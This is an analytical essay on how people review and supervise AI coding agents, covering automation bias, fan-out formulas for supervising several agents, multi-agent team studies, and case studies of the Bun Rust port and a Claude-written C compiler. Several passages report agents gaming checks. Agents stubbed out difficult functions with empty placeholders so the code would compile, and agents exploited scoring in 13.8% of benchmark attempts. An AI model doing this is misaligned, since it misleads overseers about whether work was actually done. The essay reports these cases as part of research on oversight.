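Labelling code as AI-generated can change how people review it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% where it was more complex. However, their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers took to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. The study didn't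 measure whether they found more faults.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

Bainbridge argues that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong. But operators who only watch get little practice, so their manual skills deteriorate and they find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use.

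Operators who monitor an automated plant also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Monitoring can be difficult even when nothing has failed. If a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the person monitoring it may have no good way to tell which of its decisions to accept.

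Bainbridge worried that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned from running them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise running them by hand.

A developer who writes a feature by hand remembers which designs failed and which parts seemed doubtful, while someone reviewing an agent's change may see only the finished version. Suppose the agent assumes that each customer has one delivery address. The code may be tidy and pass every test, but anyone who had worked on the ordering system would know that business customers often have several addresses.

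The comparison with industrial plants is limited because a reviewer is rarely in an emergency and can run the program, ask the agent questions or postpone the decision. Some checks need little understanding, such as opening a cited case to see whether it exists. Bainbridge's argument is therefore strongest where the fault depends on something outside the draft, or where a live service fails and nobody on the team knows the code.

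*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), based on focus groups with software engineering students, describes how students who no longer understood AI-written code could become more dependent on AI, because they needed it to find and fix the bugs. When the researchers asked one student about verification, the student described consulting a second AI model, which kept giving answers similar to the first model's.

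Working developers don't always read AI-generated code closely. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it. People who read more carefully reported accepting fewer changes that later turned out to have bugs (a correlation of −0.53, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Careful readers may also be better programmers or give AI easier tasks, so reading may explain only part of the difference.

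### When people check more

How much people check depends partly on how much effort it takes. In experiments that Lijo cites, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people weigh the effort of checking against what is at stake. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to confirm.

The experiments may make people look more careless than they would be at work, because a physician who misdiagnoses an invented patient harms nobody and a programmer in an online study won't have to repair the code. But reviewers at work often have a long queue, so time spent on one check delays the others. An editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* warns that time pressure is likely to worsen errors from automation bias. Even so, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*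 found no disproportionate number of bug fixes after AI-written changes.

If people miss errors largely because checking takes time and effort, making work easier to check should help more than telling them to be careful. Fok and Weld argue, as Lijo summarises it, that AI assistance is useful mainly when people can verify it, and that this matters even more than accuracy. By this argument, a report with 95% of its figures correct and a link from each figure to its source may be more useful than one with 98% correct and no links.

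Tests can help in the same way if they check the behaviour that matters. An agent's test may repeat the mistake in its code, so the export button from the first section could pass a test on a small account and still lose rows on a large one. Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey seemed aware of this, as they were less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. For AI-written changes, 55% said working through critical cases themselves would be enough, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones.

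Small changes probably help too, since they leave less to understand at once. The experiment by Singh and colleagues offers some support, because developers accepted fewer wrong revisions when the code was simple. But the experiment varied complexity rather than pull request size, and splitting a complicated change into ten parts could make it harder to see how the parts fit together.

### Explanations often add more confidence than accuracy

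Most of the evidence suggests that an AI's explanation of its answer does little to help people check it. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, comments describing what an assertion did gave no overall benefit, even when they were exactly right. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That difference may be due to chance, but their confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of five, a statistically significant increase.

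An AI's explanations don't always help people notice its errors. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI whether or not it was right. DHInsights describes a study of skin diagnosis in which confident AI explanations easily swayed people without medical training. AuntMinnieEurope reports a study in which clinicians who received systematically biased AI predictions were right 61.7% of the time. When the predictions came with explanations, the clinicians were right 63.9% of the time, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement.

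There is at least one promising exception. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on an experiment, published as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, in which radiologists received GPT-4's advice in different formats. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis or a list of five possible ones. The steps may have given them specific claims to check against the image. But a persuasive explanation can also raise average accuracy by making people follow advice that is usually right. To tell which happened, researchers would need to look separately at the cases where the advice was wrong.

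Other aids to checking have had mixed results. Cues that flag likely errors can direct programmers' attention to them, but *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites a study in which highlighting code by the probability the model assigned to it didn't change what programmers did. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received reviews written by a language model found more minor problems but no more severe ones, and saved no time. One possible reason is that the reviews drew their attention away from code the reviews didn't mention.

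### Remedies that reduced errors

The best direct evidence for a remedy comes from another trial with physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a green, amber or red light and a rating derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

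It isn't clear which signal helped. The benchmark figure may have corrected physicians' expectations, or the coloured lights may have shown them where the errors were. If it was the lights, the intervention provided a useful second opinion more than it reduced automation bias, and it would fail when all the models made the same mistake. A false green light might then make physicians even less likely to check.

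Another remedy is to have people think about the problem before they see the AI's answer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. Before opening a change, for instance, a code reviewer could list the cases it must handle, which would take much less time than writing the code.

People who reach a correct answer on their own can still abandon it after using AI. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had improved their accuracy.

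Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Similarly, a software team could have reviewers write some of the code in the areas they review. That would give up some of the time agents save, but might keep reviewers' knowledge current.

Teams could also plant known faults in some of the changes they review, and remove any missed ones before release. Faults would then be less rare, and the team would learn how many its reviewers overlook. If reviewers found 12 of 20 planted faults, they would probably be missing a substantial share of the real ones too, provided the planted faults were about as hard to find. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making an automatic system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Some loss of trust might be useful with code, but too much time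 spent hunting for planted faults would leave less for the rest of the queue.

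## How many agents one person can supervise

A finished change can usually wait until the next day for review, but an agent that is still working may need help sooner because it has asked a question, got stuck or begun to solve the wrong problem. Someone supervising ten agents can't watch each one constantly, as they could with a single agent, and has to decide which to look at while the other nine carry on or wait.

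Robotics researchers worked on this problem about twenty years before developers began running coding agents side by side. They needed a way to estimate how many robots one operator could control.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can keep usefully busy. It depends on neglect time, which is how long an agent works usefully without human attention, and on interaction time, which is how long the person needs at each visit to understand, check and redirect it. The usual estimate is

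fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The formula goes back to Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, which starts from the share of an operator's attention that one robot takes up. If an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, it takes up 5 of every 25 minutes, or a fifth of the person's time, so the person can run five. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the same result another way. While one agent runs for 20 minutes, the person has time to attend to four others, and the "+ 1" is the agent that is running.

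If the agents could run for 40 minutes, the same person could manage nine. But an agent that works twice as long usually produces more to check. If each visit then takes ten minutes, the person can again manage only five.

Olsen and Goodrich warned that the time a robot can work alone is not independent of the time a person spends instructing it. They imagined a robot that could work alone for a long time, but only from instructions in formal logic, which might take more time to write than the robot's independence saved. A developer who spends an hour writing a specification so that an agent can run for two hours has a similar problem, and could keep only three such agents busy.

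Running more agents at once doesn't always produce more output. Suppose a fast agent takes 20 minutes to do a job, a slow one takes 40, and each result takes five minutes to check. A person can supervise five fast agents or nine slow ones, but finishes 12 jobs an hour either way because each job needs five minutes of attention. Finished work per minute of attention is therefore a better measure of productivity than the number of agents someone runs.

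The formula also assumes that the agents are identical and that their jobs don't affect each other. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can run alone long enough for the operator to attend to the others. If one agent can run alone for only ten minutes, the operator has time for two five-minute visits to other agents, however long those agents could run. The operator could visit that agent more often than the rest, but the extra visits also take time.

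### From one robot to nine

Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with simulated robots in a maze. Eight people raced for prizes, each with 18 robots available to find ten targets. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, a second type bounced off and kept going, and a third planned a route around the obstacles it could detect. On average, each person kept 1.5 of the simplest robots moving, 2.9 of the bouncing ones and 5.1 of the planning ones.

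In a maze with fewer obstacles, the figure for planning robots rose to 9.1. On a lower-resolution display, where people had to scroll to see the whole maze, it fell to 4.0. The limit therefore depended heavily on the robot, the job and the display.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, but this gave figures that were too high. Videos showed that people redirected robots before they reached a dead end, and set shorter goals than the robots could handle because they didn't trust them with longer ones.

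*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) estimates fan-out by separating how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In the study, the two most common models both overestimated fan-out. In the example of the 20-minute agents, a developer who returns to each one after ten minutes can run only three. Returning early may still be sensible, since it can stop an agent from spending another ten minutes on the wrong approach.

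### Waiting for attention

The original formula assumes that the person attends to each agent as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that agents spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An agent may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell compared the two kinds of wait by having 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on bombing missions. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by an unnoticed problem averaged 264 seconds. In the busier of two scenarios, the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise was 36% to 67% lower when the prediction included the waits, depending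 on what help the software gave.

Some of that help backfired. One version of the display highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. Operators who used it became absorbed in fixing the future schedule and lost track of drones that needed them now. Predicted capacity fell by 36% even in the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

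Waiting usually just delays a coding agent, whereas it can put a drone in danger. If agents are cheap to run, a developer might therefore reasonably start more than the formula allows and let some wait. But the unnoticed problems in this experiment also wasted the operators' time, because Cummings and Mitchell counted those waits only when the operator was doing nothing else. A reliable alert would have saved much of that time.

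Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Someone who runs five of the 20-minute agents is busy all the time, and could run no more than three to stay below 70%.

### The cost of switching

Each time a supervisor returns to an agent, they must first remember what it was doing and why. Olsen and Goodrich thought this was probably the biggest limit on how many robots one person could supervise, however capable the robots became. Cummings and Mitchell counted it as part of interaction time but couldn't measure it separately, because they couldn't tell from mouse clicks when someone had understood a problem.

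The table applies the formula to two kinds of agent, assuming that the supervisor takes three minutes to get back into a task and that agents wait five minutes for attention.

| | Runs 20 minutes, 5 to check | Runs 40 minutes, 10 to check |
|---|---|---|
| No delays | 5 | 5 |
| Getting back into the task | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Waiting for attention | 3 | 3.7 |
| Both | 2.5 | 3.2 |

Longer runs help here even though the output to check grows in proportion, because the person has to get back into each task less often. The advantage would shrink if getting back in took longer after 40 minutes away than after 20.

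Switching between agents may also take longer as the number of agents grows. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots faster, people kept fewer of them moving, and the calculated effort per robot fell too. Olsen and Wood suggest that people with fewer robots spend less time choosing where to look next and remembering each robot's situation. If they are right, interaction times measured with two or three agents would be too low to predict how someone would cope with ten.

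### What running several coding agents involves

In June 2026, Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once (*ParallelPilot*, 2026). The interviewees estimated that they spent about 45% of their coding time with several agents running, 49% with one, and 6% without AI. They usually started a second agent because they were waiting for the first.

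Eight of the 14 people reported running three agents at once, the most common number. Most ran between two and four, and the most each person had run at one time on their own machine ranged from three to eight. One person also described handing small, separate issues to 20 agents in the cloud.

Before starting any agents, developers looked for tasks that could proceed separately and prepared the files, constraints and success criteria each agent would need. They commonly chose one main task to follow closely and left the others to check later. Nine had written reusable instructions so they didn't have to explain their preferences every time.

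They also had to stop agents from interfering with each other. If two agents edit the same file, one can overwrite the other's work or leave two versions that somebody has to reconcile. Eleven of the 14 divided the work to prevent this, and some gave each agent its own branch or working copy of the code. Two never ran two agents on the same project. Another let the changes overlap and resolved the conflicts afterwards. One developer had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

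Somebody has to test the combined program, because changes that agents make in separate copies of the code may not work together. Suppose one agent changes a function to return prices in cents, while another writes a page that expects dollars. Each change may pass its own tests, and the two may merge without conflict, but the page will show prices a hundred times too high.

Once the agents were running, developers had trouble noticing which ones needed attention. Ten of them arranged their screens so that they could see every agent at a glance, but this didn't always work. Developers most often missed errors and requests for clarification, so an agent could sit idle until its developer looked. They also learned to suspect a problem when a step ran long, such as when one that should take three minutes was still running after ten.

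Seven kept written notes of what each agent had done and decided, partly to make switching between agents easier. One developer described returning to an agent and being unable to remember, or even find, its original instructions. Another relied heavily on written summaries and said, "I'm not looking at code." Summaries help people resume a task faster, but if an agent has misunderstood the task, its summary may well repeat the misunderstanding.

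These developers were early adopters, and half were doctoral students on internships. People who maintain large commercial systems might find it harder to divide their work so cleanly.

### A tool for supervising agents

Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to help with these jobs. It uses an AI model to find tasks that edit the same files or depend on each other, and proposes which agent should do what and in what order. It records and summarises each agent's work. A dashboard lists finished, running and upcoming tasks, and a card blinks when an agent is stuck or has a question.

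In August 2026 the researchers tested the tool with 16 developers from the same company. Each developer worked on two small applications, one with ParallelPilot and one without, and had 20 minutes to complete six tickets (written requests for changes) in each. They varied which application and which way of working came first. The last three rows of the table are the developers' own ratings, from 1 to 7.

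| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |

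The headline gain of 63% is in tickets per minute. The number of completed tickets rose by 36%, though the limit of six may have hidden some of the improvement. Developers who finished all six tickets both with and without the tool took 12.4 minutes with it and 15.9 minutes without it, so they were about 28% faster with it. Much of the 63% gain therefore probably came from developers who had struggled to finish without the tool.

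The peak number of agents people ran at once rose by about one, but the tool proposes three by default. Some people may have accepted its plan, so the figure of 3.25 doesn't show how many agents they could have handled.

Developers became much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but the small improvements in control and in redirecting agents were not statistically significant. With only 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the difference is plausible, because a developer can see from a blinking card that an agent has stopped but has to understand the problem to decide what the agent should do next.

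Some participants thought they understood the work less well with the tool. Checking each agent by hand had made them work out what it was doing, and one described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". Bainbridge's plant operators had a similar difficulty when they monitored a process they no longer ran. Nine of the 16 developers said the tool didn't affect how easily they could verify the output, four said it made verification easier, and three said it made verification harder.

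The experiment also left out code review and merging, the slowest parts of the job. The researchers checked only that completed tickets matched real changes to the program. At five minutes each, reviewing six tickets would take half an hour, longer than the whole coding session, so the tool would save a much smaller share of the total time.

Other features of the experiment could have made the benefit look smaller or larger than it would be at work. People forget little in 20 minutes, so good notes might help more on projects that last for weeks. Of the eight people who used the tool first, six said they later applied its planning ideas without it, which would have made the benefit look smaller. But nearly all the participants were fairly new to running several agents, and experienced people may have less to gain. The experiment also tested the whole tool at once, so it can't show whether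 the planning or the dashboard helped more.

### Why three tools are not three agents

The interviews might suggest that people can't supervise more than about three agents. A survey of 1,488 workers, published in March 2026 by the consulting firm BCG and the University of California, Riverside, might seem to support the same limit, but it relies on workers' own reports of how many AI tools they use.

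The number of AI tools a person uses does not show how many agents they supervise. An office worker may use a chatbot, a meeting summariser and an AI search engine without running any agents, while a developer may run ten agents from a single tool. Switching between three unfamiliar products could also be more tiring than switching between three agents in one window.

People can also find it hard to judge their own working time with AI, as some did in METR's second trial. Even if their reports were accurate, people with many tools may have more varied jobs than people with few, or work for employers that keep adding software. Either could make them feel overloaded regardless of the number of tools.

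A better test would give people different numbers of agents for the same work and measure how much correct work they finished. Olsen and Goodrich proposed a similar test for robots, in which researchers add robots until performance stops improving. They noted that it takes many trials because researchers have to test each number of robots several times. The result would apply only to the agents and tasks in the test. In the maze, changing the robots alone raised the average from 1.5 to 5.1.

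People already use much larger groups of agents when they don't direct each one. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) cites an industrial report in which 16 Claude agents, working in parallel, wrote a 100,000-line C compiler.

### Letting an agent supervise the others

A coordinating agent can divide a job, assign the parts to other agents and collect the results. If a person can supervise five coordinators and each directs eight agents, that person has 40 agents working but deals directly with only five. This works only if checking a coordinator's combined result takes no longer than checking one agent's work. Otherwise, the coordinator has to do some of the checking.

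In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a team can look after its own work as well as a single agent does. In their basic team, one Claude agent acted as project manager and divided a programming job among eight other agents running the same model. They compared the team's programs with those a single agent wrote for the same job.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, so no program could meet both goals, and the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending.

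With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models. On a second job, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one job will do well on another.

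The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams mostly kept to their assigned parts. They were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to four points once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

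In that analysis, an AI model labelled the agents' behaviour after the researchers had told it how each program performed. It had to support its labels with quotations, but this information could still have made the link between behaviour and outcome look stronger than it was. On the news recommender, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

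Several obvious remedies didn't work reliably. Having agents review each other's work made little difference on the sepsis job, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety also made little difference. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

In the most reliable remedy, the project manager made one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file, and also wrote down the safety requirements for everyone. This safety lead restored much of the missing testing and repair. The written requirements didn't lead to more testing, but seem to have made agents more cautious in their own parts. Together, the two changes brought teams back to about the level of single agents on the sepsis job, and close to that level on the recommender for every model but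 one. A similar arrangement, with an independent ethics lead, also worked best when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals.

Naming a lead takes little of a person's time, so this remedy needn't reduce fan-out. But it doesn't settle how much safety is worth. A program that treats more patients catches more sepsis but costs more. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard to match, though a hospital might prefer a different balance. A good coordinator would stop and ask when two goals conflict like this, so someone has to be available to answer. The experiments used only Claude models, and teams built on other models may behave differently.

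### Several agents on one program

Srinivasan and colleagues asked whether teams of agents make the same trade-offs as single agents, while Lyu and colleagues asked whether teams write better programs. Lyu's group had OpenAI's Codex build complete programs or code libraries, either alone or with permission to hand parts to up to 20 subagents, then checked the code with tests the agents had never seen.

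On randomly chosen tasks, using subagents raised the share of tests passed by about one to five percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as using a single agent. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well.

Subagents helped more on some hard tasks, apparently because they checked more. On one task, rebuilding a database tool, a single agent using GPT-5.6 Sol stopped with a program that passed 47% of the hidden tests. With subagents, the program passed 77%. But a single agent reached 75%, at a fraction of the cost, when given one extra sentence of instructions to study the original program's behaviour first and check its own version against it. A later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 88% alone without that instruction, and subagents added only two percentage points.

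A long conversation also seemed to hold single agents back, because they kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement. Restarting with an empty conversation led to faster early progress in every comparison. A person can get some of the benefits of a team, without more agents to watch, by telling one agent to check its work thoroughly and restarting it now and then.

Subagents may still be worth their extra cost if they save human time. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a run cost under $20 if it ended when the agent considered the program finished, so a coordinator could pay for itself by sparing an engineer 20 minutes of dividing tasks and merging results. Teams of agents also wrote more modular code, with more files and shorter functions, which might be easier to review. Lyu and colleagues didn't measure either benefit because they compared programs rather than people's workloads.

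Hidden tests showed which programs were better, and on many tasks the agents could also compare their work with a finished version of the program. Someone whose agents are building something new has no such version and has to decide what the tests should check.

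## What machines can check, and what they leave to people

If a machine can check an agent's work, the person supervising that agent needs less time at each visit and can direct more agents. The time saved depends on what passing the check establishes about the work. The table compares the main kinds of automatic check.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
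| Tests | The program, some inputs and the expected results | The program gives those results for those inputs | Inputs nobody tested, and wrong expectations |
| Comparison with an older program | Both programs and some inputs | The two behave alike on those inputs | Faults they share, and inputs nobody tried |
| Static analysis | The code and a set of rules | The code breaks none of the rules the tool can check | Code that obeys the rules but does the wrong thing |
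| Automated reviewer | The change, often with the code around it | The reviewer reported no fault | Any kind of fault, at a rate somebody has to measure |
| Formal proof | A precise statement and a proof of it | The statement follows from the axioms | A statement that doesn't mean what its author intended |

An automated reviewer can look for the widest range of faults, but its approval guarantees the least.

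### Tests and older programs

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. When a team replaces a working program, the old program can supply the expected results. The team can then test far more inputs than anyone could work through by hand, running both versions on each input and investigating every difference. A difference doesn't show which version is wrong. Prisma, a database company, ran one script on an old version and a rewritten version of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Memory use kept growing on the old version and stayed flat on the new one, so the old version was at fault.

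Tests can also be wrong. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes an OpenAI audit of 138 benchmark tasks that a leading model did not solve consistently. The tests or the task description had serious problems in 59.4% of them. The share across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit left out tasks that the model solved consistently.

Agents can write tests too, but more tests don't necessarily mean better checking. In a study that Bhati cites, agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved, and many of the tests mostly displayed what the code did. Meta filters the tests its language model generates. In a trial on Instagram's code, 75% of the generated tests built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% reached code that existing tests had missed. A filter like this doesn't check whether the existing code is right, so it would keep a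 test that treats a bug as correct behavior.

Agents sometimes pass tests without doing the job. Bhati reports that researchers saw agents exploit the scoring in 13.8% of attempts on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer directed up to 64 copies of Claude at once. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, whose Claude Code runs on it. Bun consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks. Rust prevents many of these mistakes automatically. In May 2026 Claude translated the Zig code into Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year.

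The finished change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read it once. Sumner relied instead on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against both versions. In the first full run, 972 test files had failures, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the change once every test passed on every platform, without skipping or deleting any.

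The agents worked in small groups. One wrote or repaired the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. Sumner still had plenty to do:

- Before the agents started, Sumner decided to port the whole program at once and to copy its structure closely, so that the team would still recognise it. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read through the resulting guide, and tried it on three files before the other 1,445.
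- During the port, Sumner monitored the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point, agents made code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.
- Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program by hand, and read a lot of the new code beside the old.

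The stable version came out on August 20, more than three months after the merge, according to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026). It contained many other new features, so checking the port may explain only part of the delay. In the meantime, the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and continuously tested the program's parsers with generated inputs. After 100 billion runs, this testing had led to about 15 pull requests, which people reviewed.

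By July, the team had fixed all 19 faults that it knew the port had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, a check called an assertion runs in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent that Claude chose is left out of the version that users get, along with any code inside it. One of these checks contained a step that Bun needed, so a feature for web developers worked in testing versions and broke in released ones. Another fault came from a placeholder that cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects reached.

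Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had long criticized Bun's code, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why the old code had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to approve a million unreviewed lines. Tests that missed the old bugs could indeed miss new ones of the same kind. But a port only has to behave at least as well as the original, and the old tests are much stronger evidence of that. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the last Zig version. Kelley argues that Bun's team could have made some of the other improvements, such as the smaller program size, without leaving Zig.

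The new version has also had a very large trial in ordinary use since Claude Code switched to it in June. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of Rust files inside the installed program. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. That makes frequent, obvious faults unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against rare ones.

### A compiler that passed 99% of its tests

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites for C compilers.

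Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote none of the compiler's code and put most of the effort into tests and feedback. Carlini says the checks had to be "nearly perfect" because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, agents kept breaking old features as they added new ones, so Carlini set up automatic checks to block those changes.

GCC, an established compiler, helped the agents locate faults as well as detect them. The agents could work separately while they had different failing tests to fix, but compiling Linux was one large job, and all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini then had GCC compile most of Linux and gave the new compiler a random selection of the files. If the result failed to run, the fault had to involve the new compiler's files, so different agents could look for different bugs.

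The new compiler passed 99% of the tests in the suites but did worse on programs unlike them. Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from John Regehr's research group, generate random C programs to test compilers. In early results that Regehr (2026) quotes, the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

Regehr then ran YARPGen repeatedly, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the fault. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 tests with each tool found no more faults. By the rule for clean audits given earlier, the failure rate for programs like these is therefore below about one in 67,000. Regehr had to discard one of Codex's attempts because the reduced program was invalid. Otherwise, the only guidance Codex needed was the short failing programs and reliable compilers to compare against.

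A long run without failures doesn't mean that the compiler is correct. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that a tool like Csmith eventually stops finding bugs because it never generates the kinds of program that would reveal the rest. Other methods found many more bugs in established compilers after Csmith had seemed to stop finding them. Regehr expects that the agents' compiler also has bugs still to be found. It would be unfair to expect perfection, however. Yang, Chen and colleagues report in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* that every compiler they tested, all written by people, silently produced wrong code for some valid programs.

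### What static analysis can rule out

Static analysis examines code without running it, so a passing result can cover every possible input. The Rust compiler does a good deal of this analysis, and in ordinary Rust it rejects code that uses memory after releasing it or releases the same memory twice. Bun's team had previously looked for these faults by testing and careful reading, which could find some of them but couldn't show that none were left.

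These checks suit agents because they are fast and point to a particular line of code. At one stage of the port, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner's system grouped them by file and divided them among the agents.

The guarantee covers only what the rules describe. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of the memory safety that the compiler checks elsewhere. The compiler also accepted the empty stand-in functions and the placeholder for filenames, because neither broke a rule of the language.

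Other tools look for known security problems. GitHub scans agents' changes for dangerous patterns, leaked passwords and outside code with known vulnerabilities. According to Bhati, the company says these scans have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since 2025. A scanner like this could easily pass a page that shows one customer another customer's invoices, unless somebody has written a rule about who may see them.

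### How good automated reviewers are

An automated reviewer can check whether code does its job, as well as whether it follows the rules. During the Bun port, one found a bug in code that the compiler had accepted. The code called a library to close a connection, then freed memory the library was still using.

Anthropic's own test suggests that such a reviewer is a useful addition to human review. It would have caught a third of the bugs behind past incidents, all of which the company's engineers had missed. But the test doesn't show that the reviewer could replace people. It covered only bugs that had caused incidents, so it left out any that people catch and the reviewer would miss. The one-third figure also leaves out false alarms, which matter because a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug but be useless.

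*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. It compared reviews from before and after each project started using AI reviewers, and grouped the projects by how they had adopted AI.

| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Days to a decision per 1,000 lines, before AI | The same, with agents reviewing |
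|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Slowly at first, then quickly once agents arrived | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| Early and heavily, before agents | 5.4 | 5.3 |

Part of the improvement may come from dividing by the number of lines, which makes review look faster when changes get larger. Zhong and colleagues found that agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes. But the share of pull requests that waited more than two days also fell, so some of the improvement is probably real.

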